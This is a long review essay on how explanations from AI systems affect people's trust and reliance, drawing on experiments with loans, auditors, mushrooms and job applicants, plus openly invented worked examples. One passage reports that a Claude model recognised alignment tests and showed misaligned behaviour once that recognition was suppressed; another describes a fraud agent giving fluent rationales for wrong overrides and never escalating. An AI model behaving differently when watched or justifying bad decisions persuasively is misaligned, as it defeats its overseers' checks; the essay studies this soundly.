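Ben David and colleagues measured several of these outcomes in one game. Their 449 online participants each ran a lemonade stand for 14 days, choosing how many cups to make from a weather forecast and the price of lemons. They kept their winnings, paid at 2 US cents per coin. From day 3, they first chose a number, then saw an advisor's number and could switch to it.

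Five groups received advice of the same quality with different wording. One group believed that it came from a human expert. The others believed that it came from an algorithm, and read one of the following:

- **No explanation:** only the recommended number of cups, which makes this the AI-only condition.
- **General explanation:** the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands.
- **Features:** it also used the player's previous sales and market demand.
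- **Accuracy:** it used the general data and was 90% certain.

The researchers called the share of people who took each day's advice "readiness to adopt", although accepting one day's advice is closer to reliance. On day 3, 73% of those who read about the algorithm's accuracy took the advice, compared with an average of 57% in the other algorithm groups. After several days of perfect advice, acceptance across all five groups reached 85.5%. On day 7 the advisor told everyone to make ten cups, but no customers came, and the next day acceptance fell to 61%.

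Explanations seemed to reduce that fall. Acceptance dropped by 41% of its previous level in the AI-only group, which got no explanation, by 21% with the accuracy statement and by 16% with the features. Both differences from the AI-only group were only just significant (p = 0.04 and 0.05), and the paper makes dozens of comparisons, so the results need replicating. Staying with the advisor was sensible in this game because its advice became accurate again. But the explanations gave no evidence that it would, so they might also have kept people following a model that stayed inaccurate.

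Two later measures reflected adoption more closely. From day 11, players could switch on an autopilot that made the decision without showing it to them. Acceptance rose to 94%, but this figure combines autopilot users with people who still accepted the advice by hand, so it does not show how many gave up control. The researchers suggest that people were glad to avoid the decision, especially with so little money at stake.

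At the end, players said what they would pay to keep the advice. The average was 1.0 coins (about 2 cents) in the AI-only group, which saw no explanation, and 1.8 coins (about 3.5 cents) across the three versions with explanations. The share of players who still wanted the advice once it had a price did not differ significantly between these groups. A study that recorded only one of these measures would have missed that explanations raised the price people named without clearly raising the share who wanted the advice at a price.

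### From an opened explanation to a misstatement found

For action on a single case, the evaluator can follow the explanation through five stages. The auditor opens it, understands it, chooses a specific next step, carries out the step, and turns out to have chosen the right one. Multiplying the rates gives the share of explanations that lead all the way to a right step:

share = P(opened) × P(understood, if opened) × P(step chosen, if understood) × P(carried out, if chosen) × P(right, if carried out)

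Suppose two groups of auditors each review the same 1,000 flagged loans, 80 of which contain a planted misstatement. One group sees only the model's flag, while the other can also click to read an explanation. In the invented results below, a step counts as right if it uncovers the planted misstatement.

| Stage, in the group with explanations | How to measure it | All loans | Loans with a misstatement |
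|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Study records | 1,000 | 80 |
| Explanation opened | Software log | 800 | 70 |
| Understood | Auditor names the input behind the flag | 600 | 60 |
| Relevant step chosen | Auditor's written plan | 240 | 52 |
| Step carried out | Working papers | 180 | 48 |
| Step was right | Comparison with the planted errors | 45 | 45 |

Auditors opened 80% of the explanations, and 45 of the explanations led them to find a misstatement. The same group found another nine misstatements on loans where nobody had opened or understood the explanation, for a total of 54. The AI-only group found 50, so the explanations added four, and the firm would overstate their effect by crediting them with all 45.

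The explanations also added work. If each takes 90 seconds to read, reading 800 takes 20 hours. Suppose the group with explanations carried out 260 follow-up steps of all kinds, the AI-only group carried out 230, and each step took an hour. The four extra misstatements then took 50 extra hours, or 12.5 hours each. The gain of four is also uncertain. If the misstatements are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 fewer to 16 more.

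*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts a decision as an action only if people would not have taken it without the insight. Comparing loans with opened and unopened explanations within one group cannot replace a comparison with the AI-only group. In the example, 8.75% of the loans with opened explanations contained a misstatement, compared with 5% of the others, because auditors tended to open explanations for loans they already suspected. Dividing the four extra misstatements found by the 800 explanations opened gives a fairer estimate of one extra misstatement found per 200 explanations opened. This assumes that an unopened explanation has no effect.

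The final column of the table better shows what needs fixing. Across all loans, the largest drop is between understanding an explanation and choosing a step, but most of those loans were sound and needed no step. Among the 80 bad loans, auditors left ten explanations closed and misunderstood another ten, which together account for more than half of the total drop.

The evaluator can test understanding on a few randomly chosen loans, so that auditors do not read every explanation more carefully than usual. An explanation can also help auditors avoid a needless test by showing that a flag is spurious. The study should therefore count needless tests as well as missed misstatements.

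### Why people leave explanations closed

The invented opening rate of 80% may be too high. In Chan's experiment with real $10,000 loans, about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's predictions when given the choice, but only about 45% chose to see its explanations.

Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that Chan recruited 2,512 people online. Each compared pairs of unemployed borrowers who had asked a private US lender for money to live on. In each pair, the AI gave one borrower less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation and fund one borrower, or override it and fund both. Chan offered half the participants a $0.50 bonus whether or not the loan was repaid, and the rest $1.00 if it was repaid.

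The study's registered design, Chan (2025), *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, separates wanting a prediction from wanting an explanation. About a quarter of participants were to decide whether to see the prediction, so the 80% and the 45% do not describe exactly the same people. Other groups would always or never see an explanation, which allows a test of its effect on people who would not have asked for one. Some explanations described neural networks vaguely, some gave SHAP attributions for financial factors only, and some gave them for race and gender as well.

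In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap almost disappeared when the study replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, odd and even phone numbers. Participants seem to have wanted to follow a profitable recommendation without learning that it might be discriminatory, since a wish to avoid extra reading would not by itself explain the change.

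Explanations showing that race and gender had raised one borrower's predicted risk made participants 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to treat both borrowers equally. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most participants still followed the AI. Other participants could pay a small amount to cut the bonuses of those who had accepted a biased recommendation, and they imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

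These were online participants with a dollar at stake, and auditors have different reasons to leave an explanation unopened. An explanation that exposes a weak appraisal may mean more work and an argument with the client. Evaluators should therefore measure how often auditors open explanations under their real deadlines and rewards.

A second experiment removed the moral conflict and still found too little demand for explanations. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

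After this news, the price people offered for the explanation fell by 25.6%, although the explanation should have become more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, the participant now had a reason to disregard the label, and if something else had caused it, the certificate mattered much less. The price rose by 23.7% when researchers walked participants through this reasoning. An auditor who has information the model lacks may make the same mistake and skip the explanation when it would help most.

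Low use is weak evidence that an explanation is useless. The evaluator can test this by adding a group of auditors who see every explanation automatically. If that group makes better decisions than the AI-only group, but auditors who must click to see explanations do not, the firm should change how it presents the explanations before changing their content.

### When a counterfactual leads to a step

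A person who opens and understands an explanation may still be unable to act on it. For example, telling rejected loan applicants that they would have been approved with no defaults in the past five years is accurate but doesn't help them, because they cannot undo a default. A counterfactual explanation is actionable only if the person can make the change, has the resources for it, and would get the desired result from it in the real world.

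Algorithmic recourse is the study of how people can change an unfavourable decision by a model. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, set out a standard formulation by Ustun and colleagues:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = 1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's current data, a is a set of changes, and f is the model, which outputs 1 for approval. A(x) contains the changes available to this applicant. The formula defines the least costly change that reverses the decision.

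Suppose a model approves a loan if income minus 1.5 times existing debt is at least $27,000. An applicant earns $30,000 and owes $10,000, which gives $15,000, so the bank refuses. The applicant rates the effort of earning an extra $1,000 a year as 3 and of repaying $1,000 of debt as 2.

| Change | Model's result | Effort | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $12,000 more | $27,000, approved | 36 | Yes |
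| Repay $8,000 | $27,000, approved | 16 | No, the applicant can raise only $6,000 |
| Repay $6,000 and earn $3,000 more | $27,000, approved | 21 | Yes |

The last option is the cheapest. But suppose the applicant raises the $6,000 by selling a car, and so loses delivery work worth $5,000 a year. Income is then $28,000 and debt $4,000, which gives only $22,000, so the bank refuses again. The formula failed because it treated each number in the application as if it could change independently of the others. Singh and colleagues adopt this objection from Karimi and colleagues, who instead minimise the cost of actions within a causal model, which includes the effect of selling the car on income.

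Singh and colleagues add that even a reachable target may leave people unsure how to get there. They propose directive explanations, which name the actions to take, and treat finding those actions as a planning problem in which each action has a cost and a probability of working. In their study, 54 crowd workers played loan officers in 15 scenarios and ranked three explanations to send to the customer. For one refused applicant who earned $30,000, all three could build on the fact that an income above $42,000 would have brought approval. The workers' first choice was:

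- a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, in 49% of rankings;
- a general direction, such as reducing total debt, in 26%;
- the counterfactual alone in 25%.

The preference depended on the advice. When the problem was a low income, many participants found it condescending to be told to change jobs or find a second one. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared explanations of targeted advertising and loan decisions. Counterfactuals were generally less popular than lists of important features, though the gap was smaller after an unfavourable decision. Both studies recorded only preferences, so neither shows whether people would follow the advice or get a loan by doing so.

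Recourse advice can be worse than useless to an auditor. In the earlier example of the $10 million property loan, the grade would have been "pass" if the building had gained 9% in value since its appraisal instead of 6%. The auditor cannot make the building gain value and has no reason to want a "pass". A bank manager who does want one could read the same sentence as a hint to assume 9%. The useful information for the auditor is that the grade depends on the growth assumption, which they can check against recent sales. An auditor's version of the formula would search for the easiest audit test that could change the conclusion, rather than the easiest change to the borrower.

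### Matching information to actions

Evaluators can plan for such differences by writing down, before the study, what each piece of information should lead the user to do. Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, built a framework for this from earlier surveys of explainable AI. It links ten kinds of information to possible actions, such as requesting an audit, reporting a bias or contesting a decision. For instance, a borrower who sees the average interest rate at other banks might contest an offer. In the surveys, they found many ways an explanation might change someone's mind, but only seven distinct interactions with the system and six actions outside it.

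For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock-up of an AI system and asked what they would do with it. The resulting catalogue links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Most were "mental state actions", such as comparing the output with other knowledge or setting expectations. The researchers counted 2,190 of these, compared with 200 interactions with the system and 270 actions in the outside world. When asked what action some information would prompt, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more."

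Mansi and colleagues argue that the definition of actionability should include such changes of mind because they shape what people do later. That is a good reason to record them, but counting them as successes would let any persuasive explanation pass as actionable. In the audit example, they belong at the stage of understanding and should count as successes only if the auditor then takes a better step or rightly decides that none is needed. The 60 actions are what people said they would do when shown a screen that did not respond, so the catalogue lists things to measure but is not evidence that explanations cause those actions.

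It is most useful for revealing steps that designers overlook. Information about how to get help or give feedback was linked to more outside actions than any other kind of information, and users wanted to know how quickly they would get a reply. One doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes. Likewise, an explanation that identifies an outdated appraisal will achieve little if the auditor cannot get a new appraisal before signing off the accounts.

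### Judging interpretability by the decisions it changes

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, have begun to apply a similar test to their own field. Orgad and colleagues argue that the field lacks suitable evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, and that researchers should judge work by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They rate work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence shows that the action helps. A tested procedure for correcting a particular model error rates high on both scales, while a statement that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both.

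They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods not only with each other but also with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. They cite a benchmark on which those alternatives often controlled language models better. This comparison serves the same purpose as the AI-only group in a study with auditors.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view from experience. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler features. The researchers improved the technique's scores on technical metrics without knowing how useful the improvement was. They learned more from practical tasks, where their prediction that the technique would produce more robust classifiers proved largely false.

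In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes the team's favourite success, which came from Anthropic. Alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases, which is relevant to deciding whether to release the model. Nanda notes that a simple method worked better here than complex ones.

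Bau (2025) objects in *In Defense of Curiosity* that understanding can be valuable before anyone knows its use. When Galileo showed the Venetian Senate that a telescope could reveal distant ships, the senators doubled his salary. He had no practical reason to point it at the sky, where he found the moons of Jupiter and direct evidence against the Earth-centred universe. A test based on immediate decisions would have favoured spotting ships over studying the sky. After a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing one of the great questions of his time, Bau agreed and revised the story, adding that some questions matter more than others.

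Orgad and colleagues accept much of this. They do not require every project to have an immediate use, and they credit exploratory work with making later applications possible. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund research whose benefits nobody can yet name, but a much weaker reason to show auditors explanations. Reading them takes time on every loan, and the firm can test whether they help auditors find more misstatements.

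## Why stated trust and appropriate reliance come apart

Auditors who read a model's explanations may trust the model more without finding any more misstatements. An auditor may also distrust a model and still accept nearly all of its grades. An evaluator has to measure trust and behaviour in the same people to detect either pattern.

### How to test for the gap

Each auditor reports how much they trust the model, then grades a set of loans under the sequential protocol. The set must include some loans that the model gets wrong. The evaluator takes the loans on which the auditor and the model first disagreed and checks whether more trusting auditors switch to the model's answer more often when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong. The invented results below split auditors in half by trust score.

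| Auditors | Switched when the model was right (RAIR) | Kept their grade when the model was wrong (RSR) | RAIR + RSR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trusting half | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Less trusting half | 40% | 70% | 0.10 |

Trust predicts behaviour in this example, since the more trusting half switched 20 percentage points more often. But they switched more often whether the model was right or wrong, and both halves were equally poor at telling which it was.

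Dividing people into halves wastes information, so a model of every individual decision is better:

log-odds of switching = baseline + b × trust + c × model right + d × trust × model right

"Model right" is 1 when the advice is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the effect of trust on switching is b for wrong advice and b + d for right advice. If b is positive, people with higher trust accept more wrong advice. If d is close to zero, the relationship between trust and switching is about the same whether the advice is right or wrong.

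The trust rating from before the task is especially useful here, because people who have just followed a model thirty times may report trust that matches what they did. A weak correlation also needs careful reading, since random error in either measure reduces it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of behaviour score)

A good trust scale might have a reliability of 0.9, while a count of errors accepted over six loans might have a reliability of only 0.4. A true correlation of 0.5 between the two would then appear as 0.3.

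### Studies that measured both

In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. After five practice mushrooms with SHAP explanations, participants could classify each of 20 new ones themselves or delegate it to the model without seeing its answer. They earned 15 points for a right answer and lost either 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

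By the end, participants leaned towards trusting the model, yet they had delegated only 35% of the decisions to it. They were wrong on 45% of the mushrooms they decided on themselves, while the model was wrong on 20% of those delegated to it. At these error rates and with the larger penalty, participants lost about 3 points on average for each decision they kept and gained about 7 for each one they delegated.

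The researchers conclude that reported trust and trusting behaviour are fundamentally different. The weak link between individuals' scores is better evidence for this than the averages, which can't establish it alone because nobody knows what share of decisions a person with "a tendency to trust" ought to delegate. The share that people delegated accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their final trust, calculated from the published statistics. Everyone saw explanations during practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations caused the gap. Delegating a decision blind is also a bigger step than accepting advice one can inspect.

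Explanations can also change behaviour without changing trust ratings. *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) describes an experiment in which 380 people set rents for six apartments. After each person's first estimate, a supposed AI recommended a figure 10% to 20% higher or lower. The table gives the average weight of advice and average score on the trust items of Jian's scale.

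| | AI-only | With important features | With counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, higher rent recommended | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Weight of advice, lower rent recommended | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.11 | 4.82 | 5.03 |

Counterfactuals significantly increased the weight of advice when the AI recommended a lower rent (p = 0.02), but trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers separated lower from higher recommendations only after seeing that the direction mattered. They also removed 418 of the 798 people who finished, mostly for failing attention and control questions, so the result needs replicating. We also can't tell whether the extra weight was appropriate, because the AI calculated its recommendation from each person's own estimate and there was no correct rent.

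Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, used ratings from six psychology graduate students as the standard of correctness. Their 218 participants read six CVs, each with an AI score, and rated each applicant's suitability for a job. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how qualifications and skills had raised or lowered the score. The charts barely affected stated trust, but people who saw them gave ratings closer to the wrong scores, by about a third of a standard deviation. That figure is derived from the published correlation, and the test was exploratory. The researchers had expected the charts to help people notice the errors.

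People can also rely heavily on an AI they trust little. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent. One who considered AI terrible at maths explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and nobody observed whether the students behaved as they described. Still, the interviews suggest that people rely on what is available, which a questionnaire about the AI would miss. An auditor with a deadline and no property specialist to call may do the same.

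### Whether trust predicts rejecting wrong advice

Two experiments allow the more demanding half of the test, the CV experiment and one reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026). In the second, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was wrong on half of the cars, and about half the participants saw SHAP explanations. The table shows how strongly trust correlated with following the AI.

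| Experiment | Trust and following right advice | Trust and following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants (closeness to the AI's score) | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Used cars (switches to the AI's answer) | 0.17 | 0.26 |

In both experiments, people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Matschak and colleagues argue that trust increased only the following of wrong advice. Only that link was significant in their statistical model, which also included perceived transparency and responsibility. But the simple correlation between trust and following correct advice (0.17) is also significant, and it does not differ significantly from the correlation for wrong advice (0.26), with a p of about 0.25 calculated from the published correlations. Their data fit the simpler view that people who trust the AI more also follow it more in general.

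The job-applicant correlations are high partly because participants rated their trust immediately after rating each applicant. Someone who had just moved far from the AI's score was unlikely to report trusting it. On a harder test, participants' trust in the AI when it was accurate did not significantly predict what they did when it was wrong (the correlation was 0.12). If auditors rate their trust in a loan model after a demonstration on easy loans, their ratings may be a poor guide to how they will treat its mistakes.

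Participants did notice some of the errors. Their average trust fell from 2.97 out of 5 with accurate scores to 2.53 with wrong ones. They also moved 27 points away from the wrong scores, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), which includes an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. One interpretation is that people take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and pay less attention to the explanation's content.

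The CV experiment fits this account. One chart showed the applicant's final grade counting strongly against them, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade. Comparing the two would have exposed the error. But participants who saw charts reported understanding the AI better than those who didn't (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58) and stayed closer to its wrong scores.

However, their ratings of the AI's competence did not rise, so if the charts worked as a sign of competence, people did not report it. The used-car experiment is also weak evidence. People who found the AI transparent tended to consider it competent, with a correlation of 0.77, but a general liking for the AI could have raised both ratings. Explanations were assigned at random, which avoids this problem, but the correlation between receiving one and rating the AI as competent was only 0.10, which was not significant.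 Showing a placebo group charts from a different applicant would test more directly whether charts work as a sign of competence.

### The effort of checking

Over-reliance can also be a reasonable way to save effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the cost of engaging with a task against the benefit. A simple version of that calculation is:

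checking pays if chance of error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a loan model is wrong 20% of the time, a check finds half of its errors, and each error found saves the auditor $1,000 of later work. A check is then worth $100 on average. If checking means rereading the whole file, which takes $150 of the auditor's time, the auditor will accept the model's grade. If an explanation identifies an outdated appraisal that the auditor can confirm for $25, checking becomes worthwhile. The auditor's trust could be the same in both cases, and it could even be low, since few people would express much trust in a model they expect to be wrong on one loan in five.

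Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected over-reliance. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did without an explanation. This is strong evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. It may also explain some of the disappointing results in other studies, where reading the explanation did not make the answer any easier to check.

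### Explanations that don't help people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, so describing the model's reasoning is not enough. A person can trace a proposed route through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. But an auditor who learns that the age of an appraisal added 0.20 to a risk score still has to find out what the building is worth. Fok and Weld also argue that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

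This fits the earlier contrast between the factory workers and the fraud analysts. But the CV experiment shows that people may not verify an answer even when they can. Participants gave the wrong scores more weight even though the evidence against the wrong charts was on the same page. An evaluator should therefore record both whether the explanation points to the appraisal and whether auditors open it.

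### When the explanation itself is wrong

An AI's explanation can be wrong when its advice is right, or right when its advice is wrong. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of error in *Imperfections of XAI*. They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer, which was correct for six of the birds. Some participants also saw three similar photographs, and others read a description. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named. Half of the explanations were incorrect.

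The 42 experts who saw photographs resisted the AI's mistakes less often when the photographs were correct, meaning that they showed the species the AI had named. When the AI was wrong, the experts kept their own right answer 29% of the time if the photographs were correct and 57% of the time if they were incorrect. Three matching pictures of the wrong species apparently made the AI's mistake more convincing, while mismatched pictures led the experts to suspect a problem. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers' definition made this an incorrect explanation, although it showed the right bird.

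Incorrect explanations made non-experts less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. Those shown photographs switched 26 percentage points less often if the photographs did not match the answer. Those given written descriptions switched only 3 points less often if the description contained a mistake. Non-experts' overall accuracy with photographs was 49% when the explanations were correct and 37% when they were not.

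Spitzer and colleagues' results help explain poor reliance, but they don't show what happened to stated trust. They also show why an evaluator should vary whether the explanation is correct separately from whether the advice is correct. If every wrong grade in a study comes with an obviously faulty explanation, the study will overstate how well auditors catch errors.

### How people judge their own ability and responsibility

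People's reliance on a model also depends on how good they think they are at the task, which a questionnaire about the model does not measure. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals chose, for each case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing its answer. Before starting, about half of them saw charts of how the AI generally used each input and three worked examples. In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. In the second, 200 people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans.

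| Outcome | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agents: apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Estate agents: average error, all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |
| Finance professionals: loans delegated | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Finance professionals: overestimate of own accuracy | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Finance professionals: correct predictions | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Finance professionals: expected accuracy of the AI | 69.7% | 68.8% |

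Every difference was significant except the last. The explanations changed what people did and improved the results without changing how accurate people thought the AI was. People became less sure of themselves, mainly when they saw that the AI's logic differed from their own. This is some of the best evidence in favour of explanations, and it goes against a strict reading of Fok and Weld, because the charts did not let anyone verify any individual answer. However, people used the charts to choose whom to assign a case to, rather than to judge an answer already on the screen.

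The drop in confidence was only partly justified. On loans that people usually got wrong, their confidence fell from 67.5% to 61.0%, still far above their accuracy of about 46%. On loans that they got right about 80% of the time, it fell from 69.8% to 66.2%, although it was already too low. The estate agents were also right to delegate more, because the AI alone had an average error of only €113,524. If an AI were less accurate than its users, an explanation that lowered their confidence could do harm.

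Explanations may also change how people think about the task. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, ran experiments with 607 laypeople playing an investment game and 153 property experts pricing apartments. Those who saw explanations weighed the available information differently and revised their beliefs about what mattered. Confirmation bias affected these revisions, so misconceptions could persist. The changes also carried over into related decisions. An auditor could learn a loan model's errors this way and repeat them on loans the model never graded. The estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* showed no such change, perhaps because they saw the explanations only once, before the task began.

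Another possible cause is that people who understand how an AI reached its answer hold it more responsible for the outcome, and so check less. In the used-car experiment, participants who assigned more responsibility to the AI also followed more of its wrong advice (correlation 0.32). Matschak and colleagues see this as a side effect of explanations, but the experiment gives little support for that. Participants were randomly assigned to receive an explanation or not, and receiving one correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with assigning responsibility to the AI and with following wrong advice. Neither correlation is significant in a sample of this size. The participants also had little at stake, unlike an audit partner who signs the opinion.

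### Fluent rationales from language models

Language models make the gap harder to close because they can produce a well-written justification for almost any answer. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had a language-model agent investigate 60 simulated payments, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up a conventional classifier's score for each payment, the SHAP explanation of that score, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It then gave a verdict with a written rationale.

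The classifier alone was right on 43 payments and the agent on 39. They disagreed on eight payments, all of which the classifier flagged and the agent cleared. The agent was wrong on six of them. In one of those six, a fraudulent payment of about 411,567 went to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 68%. In its rationale, the agent called that score the strongest evidence, but cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. It gave the same kind of reason in all eight disagreements. The agent could have referred any payment to a human, but never did.

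Eight disagreements are too few to establish that the agent was worse than the classifier, since eight fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly 29% of the time. The agent also ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model than the best available in late 2026. The more durable finding is that the agent gave coherent rationales for its bad overrides too, so a reviewer could not have used coherence to find them. Sharma could still use the stored record to identify the faulty comparison that the agent kept making, which the verdicts alone would not have revealed.

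No one in that study had to decide whether to believe the agent. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested that decision with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources give readers something to check, as the maze experiments suggest. Inconsistencies can warn readers, much like the mismatched bird photographs, so a developer who edits them out may remove a useful clue.

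### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before accepting advice, for example by having them answer first, wait, or ask for the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Choosing a design by user satisfaction would therefore have meant rejecting the most effective one. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, notes that the designs did not improve overall performance compared with ordinary explanations.

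Forcing people to wait or to give their own answer first also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 loans adds more than eight hours, so a firm might require a first answer only for large loans or those where the model's confidence is low.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In Tim Miller's evaluative AI framework, proposed in 2023, the system presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, and the user decides what to examine. An auditor would see the reasons for "pass" and for "substandard", but no grade from the model.

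Kornowicz tested this with people who estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Separate groups had no help, a recommendation, the evidence, both together, or evidence that appeared only on request. The last group represented Miller's proposal. The experiment used the Brier score, on which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (estimated probability − outcome)²

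The outcome is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise, so an estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person did and 0.64 if not. Evidence on request did not significantly improve participants' estimates, and they made little use of it. With only four estimates from each participant, luck affects the scores a lot, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

An earlier test by Le and colleagues found that showing evidence for several options improved decisions without slowing them. Their participants classified house prices using six features instead of 20, and saw some of the evidence without having to ask. Not having to ask may matter, because people often leave explanations closed. In the mushroom experiment, a related design that let people change a mushroom's features and see how the prediction changed had no significant effect on satisfaction or delegation.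 On the evidence so far, an audit firm has little reason to remove recommendations, though it could try showing the case against each grade by default.

### Showing uncertainty

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing people a model's confidence in each answer helped them match their trust to its reliability, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. People also need knowledge that the model lacks. For example, a low confidence score on a loan's grade is of little use to an auditor who finds the loan equally hard to grade.

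Another way to express uncertainty is a prediction set, a list of possible answers that grows when the model is less sure. The method ensures that the list contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Kornowicz cites a 2024 study by Cresswell and colleagues in which prediction sets improved people's accuracy at classifying images. They would suit a bank that uses many loan grades. If the only grades were "pass" and "substandard", an uncertain model would list both, which leaves the auditor to decide without the model's help.

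### Training people on the model's errors

Auditors could also learn where a model fails before they start using it. In the 100-loan example, knowing that the model was unreliable on office buildings would have helped more than the explanation did. The estate agents' results show that a short introduction can improve later decisions, but that introduction covered the AI's general logic, not its mistakes. Participants in the mushroom experiment saw the model's answers on five practice cases and learned whether each answer was right. But a model that is right 80% of the time makes about one error in five cases, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

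A proper test would give one group of auditors a set of past loans that the model had misgraded, sorted by type, and give another group the same amount of practice on ordinary loans. Both groups would then grade new loans with the model. The new loans should include kinds of model error that the auditors' training did not cover, because auditors who have learned to distrust the model on office buildings may check it less carefully on everything else.

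## Auditors who use a model as evidence

Explanations probably make financial auditors somewhat more willing to accept a model's advice, but there is little evidence about modern AI. The clearest increases come from two experiments with expert systems, published in 1995 and 2006. In the most relevant recent experiment, a fuller explanation raised acceptance of an AI system's estimate, but the increase could easily be due to chance. In other experiments, changing how the system was described or how secure auditors felt about their own skills also affected how much weight they gave to AI.

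### Experiments with expert systems

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. The system offered three types of explanation. If it had graded property loans, they might have looked like this:

- **Trace**, the steps it took: "The appraisal is over 12 months old, so the value rises by 6%."
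- **Justification**, the reason behind a step: "Old appraisals miss recent price changes."
- **Strategy**, the overall plan: "Value the building first, then compare it with the loan."

Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and nobody can readily verify them. A persuasive explanation can also do the most harm in those fields, because users have little else to judge the advice by.

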